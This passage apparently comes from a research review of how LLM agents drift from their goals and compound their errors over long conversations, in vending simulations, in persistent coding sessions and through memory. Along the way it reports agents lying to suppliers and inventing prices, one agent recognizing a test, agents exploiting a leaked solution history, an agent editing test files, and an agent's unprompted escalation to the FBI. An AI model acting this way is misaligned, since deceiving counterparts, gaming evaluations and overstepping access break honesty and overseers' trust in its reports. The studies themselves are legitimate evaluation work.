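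Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The team recommends asking the model to summarize all the requests and starting a new conversation from the summary.

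The cause may be a habit that training can correct. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives this some support. Its training method taught Llama-3.1-8B, among other things, to hold back its answer while information was missing, and raised its accuracy in these conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. An agent with this training would make fewer early mistakes, but the result does not show that it would recover better from those it still made.

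### Editing histories that models wrote themselves

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore took finished conversations of the kind that Laban and colleagues designed and replaced all of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model rewrite its final answer. Two of their five models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, were from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, these two still scored 0.14 and 0.16 lower over several turns than with complete instructions, compared with 0.19 lower for GPT-4o.

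Removing the old answers raised the average score by only 0.027, because large gains and losses nearly canceled out. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, the removal turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores for calls to outside software rose by 0.22, while scores for writing code fell by 0.13, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful even if it contains mistakes. Replacing the old answers with filler of similar length gave almost the same result, so the shorter history does not explain the effect.

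Li and colleagues also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements changed nothing and about one in nine made it worse. An answer's influence was almost unrelated to its distance from the end of the conversation, so a rule that deletes the oldest turns would often miss the harmful ones.

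Some of these improvements are luck, because a failed conversation may succeed on a second try without any edit. To measure this, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations of the open model Qwen3-14B both with and without edits. Single replacements still improved the score by 0.085 on average. They ran no such control for the newer models.

Finding the harmful turn without trying every replacement is a separate problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once told where it is.

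### From repeated errors to repeated goals

An agent can also keep pursuing a goal it should have dropped. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio over many quarters. The instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news articles and emails that favored a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, but contained no orders to adopt it.

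Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift through action was 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured how much more of the portfolio remained in unsuitable stocks at the end than in the baseline.

An explicit instruction to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift under pressure. Agents had more difficulty when they had to switch goals, pursuing profit first and then reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. Drift grew with the length of the first phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally, through inaction, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally more likely to keep stocks from the first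 phase than to buy more of them.

Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so the distance between the instructions and the current step explains little of the drift. Filler text also did not reproduce the style shift in long coding sessions. Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's answers and tool calls with random text. Drift scores rose with the amount of random text in the history, which suggests that agents match the pattern of their earlier turns.

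The random-text test provides limited evidence because an agent that copies gibberish cannot buy or sell anything, so it automatically gets a high drift score whether or not it has adopted the wrong goal. Models that copied more also tended to drift more in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

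They also let models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Claude had never bought unsuitable stocks after its own profit phase, but it did after one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, developed the exchange of histories into a larger experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

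$$D = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{G-B}{T},$$

where $G$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $B$ the money in stocks that violate it, and $T$ the total budget. $D$ is 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks and 1 if all of it is in unsuitable ones. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to 0.

Over 30 steps under pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the history of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had the model trade for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift as soon as they took over. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

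In the goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini ran for 16 or 32 steps, then for ten more after the goal switched, before the new model took over. A separate test reversed the goal within a single model's own run. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand lower emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. The table shows which models reliably followed the current goal in the last ten steps.

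| Model | After 30 steps under pressure | After 16-step switch | After 32-step switch | After reversal of its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | no | no | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | no | no | no | mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | no | no | no | no |
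| Qwen3-235B | no | no | no | no |

A "no" after a switch often means that the model kept the old stocks, which is a milder failure than adopting the wrong goal. A model that takes over inherits the portfolio as well as the text, so its score cannot reach zero until it sells those stocks. In the 32-step version, most models spent new money correctly but kept what GPT-4o-mini had bought, although the instructions told them to use the whole budget. Unclear instructions can contribute to such failures. When Menon and colleagues left out the explicit requirement to include existing stocks, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly even after the 30 steps under pressure.

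The reversal test avoids this ambiguity. Agents almost always pursued one goal or the other completely, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model kept pursuing profit. Their histories contained no mistakes, since every earlier action had been right under the old instructions. Editing an agent's standing instructions mid-run may therefore not change its behavior.

Nobody has explained why GPT-5.1 resisted drift in every version. Models that generally rank their standing instructions above later user messages do not always resist drift better. In a direct test of this ranking, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini put their standing instructions first in every run. Qwen3-235B came next but still drifted widely. The Gemini models coped well with the reversal, although they usually followed the user in the direct test.

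The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ranks patients in an emergency room queue. Its instructions are to put insured patients first, but messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients push it to treat the sickest first. Drift here is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over a history written under pressure, while both Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did after a goal switch.

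Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may have made recovery easier. But two newer models, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, drifted in the emergency room task even without an inherited history. A model may prioritize the sickest patients because of a built-in preference for that goal, in which case the drift has little to do with its context.

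### How often agents produce such histories

These experiments compare runs that differ only in their history, so they can show that the history changes what an agent does next, but not how often an agent would write such a history itself. In the stock simulation, the models that inherited drift from GPT-4o-mini had produced almost no drift in their own 30-step runs. Qwen3-8B never corrected the wrong number that Serval planted, but it made no numbering errors when left alone. Such agents can run steadily for a long time and still be unable to recover once an error or drift enters their history.

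An agent can also inherit errors when one model takes over from another. A company may use a cheap model for routine work and switch to a stronger one when the cheap one gets stuck, which is when the history is most likely to contain errors. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context closely when several agents share a long task. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, and its successors may be more or less prone to this problem.

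Sinha and colleagues roughly estimated how often agents repeat their own mistakes when no errors are planted. In annotated transcripts of failed runs, they found agents repeating earlier mistakes, such as rewording the same fruitless search, in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants). These are shares of failed runs, so the shares of all runs are lower. Reading a transcript also cannot establish that the first mistake caused the later ones, since an agent may repeat a failed search simply because it has no better idea.

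## Whether drift keeps growing or settles

When an agent starts to depart from its instructions, the departure may level off or grow until the agent stops doing useful work. Published studies have found both. In short conversations and long coding sessions, researchers have measured shifts that stay within bounds. In simulated businesses, some agents misread a single delivery notice and never sold anything again. The two kinds of study differ in run length, and the first measures wording while the second measures money.

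### A line fitted to eight turns

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles. They compared three small open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B) with GPT-4.1 on two tasks. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to keep to three bullet points and a formal tone while the user pressed for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the second, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations of about ten turns with a service agent.

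The difference from GPT-4.1 did not grow steadily on either task. To estimate where it would settle, Dongre and colleagues plotted each change in the drift $D_t$ against its value just before the change, and fitted a line:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t.$$

They interpret a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force, because $D$ then tends to fall after high values. The average change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$, which they call the equilibrium. The same equation implies that each turn multiplies a deviation from $D^*$ by $1+b$.

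| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Factor $1+b$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force, because noise alone produces one too. Suppose that each turn's drift $D_t$ is a fixed mean plus an independent random term $\varepsilon_t$. The change from one turn to the next is $\varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t$. A high $\varepsilon_t$ raises $D_t$ and lowers the following change by the same amount, so in a long series the slope is −1. The line explains half of the variance in the change, and the other half comes from $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and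 LLaMA-3.1-70B have slopes close to −1, and each explains 49% of the variance. If these series are noise, the estimated equilibrium for each is its average drift.

The series are also short. An eight-turn series gives only seven changes, and the rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report match fits to seven changes. With so few points, chance alone typically shifts the slope by about 0.4 in either direction. Even a random walk, which has no tendency to return to any level, usually gives a negative slope over seven changes, because its highest value can only be followed by a lower one.

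If the noise explanation is right, a deviation in one turn doesn't affect the next, so the data are evidence against rapid compounding over eight turns. They provide little evidence about whether a model would return to its usual behavior after something had pushed it far away.

The best-known result in the table is the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 when LLaMA-3.1-8B received reminders of its goal. Taken literally, the slope behind the 17.6 describes an unstable loop. Each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% each turn, as with a gradient step that is too large, and after eight turns it would be 19 times its original size. More likely, the reminders pushed the drift down at two points and it then rose again, a pattern that a straight line fits badly. In either case, the model would not settle at 17.6. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimate rose slightly with reminders.

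The customer conversations are better evidence that reminders help. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6–12%, depending on the model. Another language model judged how well the answers aligned with the customer's goal and rated them about 3.4 out of 5, up from 2.8. For some models, the drift resumed in later turns.

The theoretical bound on drift turns negative when reminders are strong, but it can be repaired. It subtracts the strength of the reminders from the noise, as though reminders made drift less variable. In a linear version of the recurrence, a constant reminder lowers the level around which drift varies and leaves the variation unchanged. For example, if half of each deviation carries over to the next turn, the noise is at most 1 and the reminder has strength 2, the level falls by 4 and drift stays within 2 of the new level. The original formula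 gives a maximum deviation of −2.

Eight turns are too few to detect a slow trend. The noise in the LLaMA-3.1-70B series is about 4.3 per turn, so the standard error of a trend fitted to eight turns is about 0.7 per turn. A steady rise of 0.5 per turn would be indistinguishable from noise, but it would double the drift within 30 turns. Some of the measured difference may also be permanent, because a small model words its answers differently from GPT-4.1 even when both pursue the same goal.

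### An early shift in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues tested their 23 models on copies of the context taken at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 agent steps and six compactions. The loss of the usual assistant style did not grow over the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored below its filler control at every point, by an average of 0.72 on the scale from 0 to 3.

Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled all 57 sessions at ten evenly spaced points each. The shift was present at the first point and shrank slightly afterwards. Closer sampling of the first 1,500 steps of the main session showed that some models changed almost immediately, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. This pattern is a bounded offset, one of the four outcomes that control engineers distinguish.

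Most of the tests used a fixed-size window, so late samples contained no more text than early ones. This could have hidden drift building up slowly, so Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with complete histories and found the same pattern.

Compaction made almost no difference to the shift. Across 169 compactions, the shift changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the 0.08-point margin that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no change. This would make sense if almost any real working text causes the shift, because an agent that resumes work after a compaction soon has such text in its context again.

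The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over the 57 sessions was only 0.165 points. Scores from judge models in five families differed on whether the average shift was positive or negative, and the pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The scores were consistent about which models shifted more than others. In tests added in September 2026, newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

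The experiment also tested only part of the feedback loop. The researchers kept every test answer out of the session, so an answer in a changed style could not influence later ones. In the comparison of 23 models, all of them read a transcript that Claude had written. The results therefore show how a context changes a model, but not whether the changed model would write text that changes it further. No one has yet tested the 23 models on histories they wrote themselves.

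The exchange that restored the usual style is about 78 tokens long. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and a second asks for a bare shell command and shows an example. A scripted acknowledgment follows each. The effect did not fade over the stretches Ding and colleagues tested.

They then compared this anchor with a placebo, an exchange of the same structure that didn't mention the assistant's role. The anchor raised compliance with four other strict output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but the placebo did equally well. Repeating the original instruction also restored the style, and the anchor brought even models that had barely shifted close to the top score. The anchor seems to work as a general interruption rather than by correcting a specific fault. A simple reset may therefore be enough for an operator, who still can't infer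 from its success what caused the shift.

A change in a model's manner is also different from a failure at its task. Models answered questions such as "Who are you?" almost the same way after real work as after filler, but they answered questions about favorite programming languages or beautiful code quite differently. The improvement in tool calls nearly vanished when the history concerned a different task, as expected if it came from useful details in the context. The improvement also remained statistically significant for only one of three models when Ding and colleagues counted missing and unreadable tool calls as failures. The broken output formats occurred mainly in older models, and newer ones often followed the required format almost perfectly.

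### Runs that end in a loop

Financial performance is a stricter test than consistency of style. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. An agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and have a sub-agent fill the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The model's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent could store notes elsewhere.

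Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task for five hours. But in one of its runs it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong, and few of these recovered.

The trigger was usually trivial. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods arrived later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem. Instead, in its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then answered every prompt to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed.

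Other models got stuck in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in text instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It sent a new demand every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. This is the clearest example of drift growing with each pass through the loop, because the supplier had done nothing to justify the escalation.

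One rare recovery shows that such a state need not be permanent. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and did little useful work for more than 700 messages. Around message 1,080, it noticed that a delivery email it had already read was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, succeeded and resumed sales.

These runs resemble the earlier toy model with two resting levels, in which a small disturbance dies out but a larger one moves the agent to a state of constant failure. The harness may have helped keep the agent in that state. Whenever the model failed to call a tool, the harness sent the same sentence telling it to continue. After enough of these exchanges, a 30,000-token window would contain little except refusals and identical prompts. Backlund and Petersson could have tested this by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same bank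 balance and stock, but they did not. If the copy had resumed sales, that would have been strong evidence that the context was keeping the original agent stuck.

They tested whether the failures begin when the context fills up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window became full, and found a correlation of only 0.167. This figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its window did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even this higher value does not prove that a full window leads to failure, because a model that uses many messages per day takes fewer days both to fill its window and to reach the message limit.

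There is also better evidence against a full context window as the trigger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window. But this evidence concerns only the amount of text. An agent can run with a full window for weeks without harm and then be harmed by text that enters it later.

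These runs failed abruptly, even though the average number of tool calls per day fell gradually over the simulation. The average falls smoothly when several runs stop suddenly on different days. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline in the two best models to the falling number of runs still in progress, although o3-mini also had long periods of inactivity.

### Newer models over a simulated year

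The best newer models no longer show this decline. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds, but the agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deterioration.

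GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, with a stated uncertainty of $1,074. This small spread makes it very unlikely that one of the runs collapsed early. If one had ended near zero, the other four would have needed to average about $19,400, and the uncertainty would have been almost $4,000 even if it were a standard error. GPT-6 Sol follows with $14,428 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models in one family can improve quickly. Grok 4.3 made $35, and Grok 4.7 made $10,537.

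Five successful runs can't rule out an occasional collapse. If one run in three failed, all five would still succeed 13% of the time. The later benchmark changed the tools and instructions along with the models, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

A low score does not necessarily indicate instability. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's result. An agent that bargains badly all year falls short of that amount without drifting.

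Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a benchmark where AI models run a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its suspicion reduced its earnings for much of the year, but it is unclear from the report whether the suspicion grew.

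High earnings can also conceal bad behavior. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 made up a competitor's prices, in one run as early as day 6. A lie that early is more likely to reflect a tendency the model already had than slow drift. Testing whether a long run makes lying more common would require counting lies per negotiation over the year, since the final balance does not record them.

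### Slower growth without collapse

An agent can also keep a business profitable while its decisions stop improving. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models each run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, three times each. The machines were in factories, schools, homes, shops and offices, shared one warehouse, and cost money to restock on every visit. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan, so none failed as the early vending agents did.

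But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a program that reordered stock by fixed rules. It averaged 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program and between 92,000 and 148,000 for the other models. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets also grew more slowly from day 136 to day 165 than from day 16 to day 45.

Some late decisions look like habits that no longer fit the situation. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. The order included 80 more units of a product that had not sold in that period, when 2,158 units were already in the warehouse. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than it had, corrected the mistake, then made exactly the same request and the same correction five days later. The feedback led it to fix each error but not to change the plan that had produced it.

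Shi and colleagues caution that these cases do not show how common such behavior is, and that the slowdown may have other causes. Weather, holidays and accumulated stock also affected growth. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs, gross profit rose, but higher warehouse and visiting costs offset most of the increase. Those costs can come from stock the agent bought weeks earlier, so a fresh agent taking over the business might also have had a poor month.

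Running two copies of the agent on the same business from day 136 would separate these explanations. One would keep its history, and the other would start with an empty context but the same cash, stock and machines. If the fresh copy did better, the old context would be the cause. If both did equally badly, the cause would be the state of the business or the model's general ability. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether drift caused the slower growth.

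### Vending machines in real offices

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also put agents in charge of real vending businesses, beginning with Project Vend. Futurism reports that in a later trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

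Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes less dramatic problems in the company's own deployments. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent sold store credit at its reduced "happy hour" price, which amounted to borrowing from customers on very bad terms. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

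These deployments show that an agent can lose money in ways a simulation may not capture, but they are poor evidence about long-term stability. An agent that is too eager to please can make a bad offer on its first day, so a loss is not necessarily a sign of drift. Staff also intervened, and each intervention may have stopped an error from returning to the agent's context. A business that survived might have failed without that help, so it is unclear how long the agent would have remained stable alone.

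## What carries over through files, memory and the outside world

An agent's actions also change things outside its conversation. It may write a script to disk, save a note for later or move a meeting. If it runs the script or sees the new meeting time a week later, the result of its earlier action becomes input. These feedback loops are slower than the one through the transcript, and they continue after the transcript is compacted or a new conversation starts.

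### The same tasks with and without a reset

Froger and colleagues compared fresh and persistent sessions on two existing benchmarks and graded both the same way. In GAIA2, an agent manages a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes real issues from 11 software repositories. A persistent session covered up to 20 GAIA2 tasks or 40 coding tasks. On GAIA2, everything carried over, including the agent's changes to the phone's data. On SWE-Bench Pro, the conversation and the agent's home directory carried over, but each task started from the developers' own version of the code, so a bad patch could not damage later work.

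The table shows success rates in percent, first in fresh sessions and then in persistent ones.

| Model | GAIA2, searching | GAIA2, executing | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |

On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. None of the individual changes for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 is clearly different from zero. A damaged repository cannot explain DeepSeek's loss on the coding tasks, so the cause must be in the conversation or the saved files.

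Models solved tasks less consistently in persistent mode, which the averages don't show. Froger and colleagues ran every GAIA2 task five times and every coding task three times in each mode. The share of tasks that a model solved in every run fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, while the share it solved at least once barely changed. One likely reason is that each persistent run builds up its own history, so two attempts at the fifteenth task start from different states.

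The size of this effect is uncertain in one prominent case, GPT-5.4. It reportedly solved 36.9% of the coding tasks in all three persistent runs, down from 44.5% in fresh ones. But the persistent-run figures are inconsistent. If it solved 36.9% of tasks every time and 60.2% at least once, its average could be at most 52.4%, yet the reported average is 53.6%. If the 60.2% and 53.6% figures are right, the drop was at most about 4 points instead of 7.6.

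All three models also wrote 20–60% fewer tokens per task than in fresh sessions. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was full. The change in GAIA2 success showed no clear relationship to a task's position in the sequence, so in control terms the effect is a bounded offset.

A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, did much worse, succeeding on 45.8% of the coding tasks in fresh sessions and 25.6% in persistent ones. As the persistent session went on, it solved fewer and fewer tasks, almost stopped running tests, and increasingly handed in empty patches. This looks more like slow drift, at least over 40 tasks. Some of the decline may be because later tasks were harder, since the tasks followed the history of each repository.

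### Scripts that outlive their assumptions

In persistent GAIA2 sessions, the agents wrote many more Python scripts, which stayed in the home directory for later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Such a script can succeed at first if the contact the task requires is among those 130. If a later task needs someone further down the list, the script returns a plausible but incomplete answer without an error message.

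Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 persistent runs in which a script collected data page by page. Runs succeeded 77.2% of the time if the script stopped at a fixed limit, and 86.7% if it checked that it had retrieved every record. This comparison is observational and pools models and tasks without adjustment, so if weaker models wrote more of the fixed-limit scripts, that would explain part of the difference.

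The error in such a script persists without growing, like the wrong number that Serval planted in a running count. Reuse can also save work without doing harm. On the coding tasks, all three frontier models inspected 24–32% fewer files than in fresh sessions, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost no accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort the most and made broad edits early. It modified existing test files 542 times to accommodate those edits, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

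A persistent session can also preserve a forbidden shortcut. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake let agents read the repositories' later history. Agents in persistent sessions found the official solutions there during the first tasks and reached 100% success by the third, which would have looked like very fast learning on a graph of success rates. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered.

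### Larger and smaller context windows

Compaction does not seem to be the main cause of the losses, because a larger window did not help. Froger and colleagues expanded the window for the coding tasks from 200,000 to 1 million tokens, enough to keep nearly the whole history, and every model did worse. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its level in fresh sessions, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 points and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points.

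They also shrank the window to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2. This lowered success by 2–12 points even in fresh sessions, because the agents had to summarize in the middle of a task. Two of the three models wrote more in persistent sessions than in fresh ones, as they regenerated information the summaries had lost. However, Opus 4.6 did better on search tasks in a persistent session (88.4%) than in a fresh one (82.8%), so carried material can be more useful when the window is small.

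Froger and colleagues conclude that three effects compete: long histories impair the model, summaries lose information, and agents adapt to the context they carry, which saves effort but also spreads unchecked assumptions. Changing the window size only trades one effect against another. For example, a summary partly undoes the adaptation. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as much as in fresh sessions in the two coding tasks before a summary and 46% as much in the two tasks after it, but its success rate did not clearly recover.

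These tests do not identify the cause of any particular failure. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of damaged data, lossy summaries, outdated beliefs and reduced effort.

### Training in persistent sessions

Agents normally train on tasks that each begin with an empty context, so they never encounter in training the situations that a long session produces. Froger and colleagues' method, Seq-RL, starts from saved sessions of about 100,000 tokens each, which Muse Glimmer-30B produced before the training. The model had solved only about a quarter of the tasks in these sessions, so the histories contain many realistic mistakes. From each saved session, the model works through six more tasks without a reset, and it does this eight times. The training reinforces what the model does in those six tasks and leaves the saved history unchanged.

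The reward for task $i$ also depends on how the later tasks go:

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\bar r_{\text{later}},$$

where $r_i$ scores the task itself and $\bar r_{\text{later}}$ is the average score of the remaining tasks. The last task counts only for itself. The weight on later tasks is small. A shortcut that solves the current task perfectly and ruins all the others still earns 0.85.

All the training tasks were in the style of GAIA2. The table shows how each version of the training affected success on SWE-Bench Pro, which the training did not include.

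| Training | Fresh (%) | Persistent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks from an empty context | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a saved session | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row from an empty context | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Practice on a saved session accounts for nearly all the improvement. Adding the sequences of six tasks mainly made the agent use fewer output tokens, with a 41% reduction on the coding tasks. Without the reward for later tasks, persistent success was 39.1% instead of 42.0%. The error ranges overlap, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence.

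After Seq-RL, the agent still wrote only about half as much as in fresh sessions, but it spent 2.7 turns per task running tests, up from about 1.1. This fits the experiment in which a small transformer balanced a pole well only if its training had included recoveries from small errors. The Seq-RL result covers only one model, with 30 billion parameters, and a gap of 6 points remains.

### Stored experience and the errors in it

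Some agents keep a separate memory of finished tasks and look up similar ones when given a new task. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes several such systems as closed feedback loops. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents with this kind of memory, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One queried hospital records, one planned a car's path and one classified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right.

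Storing every finished task did not help. The hospital agent was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples and 13.0% of the time when it also stored all its own work. The driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%, and the network agent's hardly changed. With a filter that compared each result with the known correct answer and stored only good ones, the hospital agent reached 38.9% and the driving agent 50.9%.

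To test whether errors in the records caused the decline, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent performed better with the corrected records, and without a strict filter the difference grew during the run. Starting accuracy probably matters a lot, because an agent that gets five of six tasks wrong fills its memory mainly with errors.

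Deleting a bad record from an agent's memory may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) considers agents that derive general rules from their past runs. A faulty rule leads to faulty actions, which the agent records. Even after the rule is deleted, the agent may derive it again from those records. The same problem arises when an engineer resets an estimated parameter but refits it to the old data.

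In one comparison, agents either kept such rules for later tasks or discarded each one after a single use. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time when it kept the rules and 54.7% when it discarded them. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 92.7% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues found only statistical associations between earlier faulty rules and later ones, and they do not claim that such memories inevitably get worse.

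*Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that accumulates experience without consolidating it can eventually perform worse than one with no memory. Whether this happens depends on the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the household tasks, ExpeL, an established rule-storing method, lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% for a simple agent without memory to 7.2%. The same method raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0%.

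Labeling the records an agent wrote itself may not solve the problem. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found that such labels change outcomes only if they correlate with the truth, which they did not in its tests. New entries can also push out useful old ones, although *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reduced this loss from 2.3% to 0.7% by protecting entries with a good track record.

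### Correct experience that goes out of date

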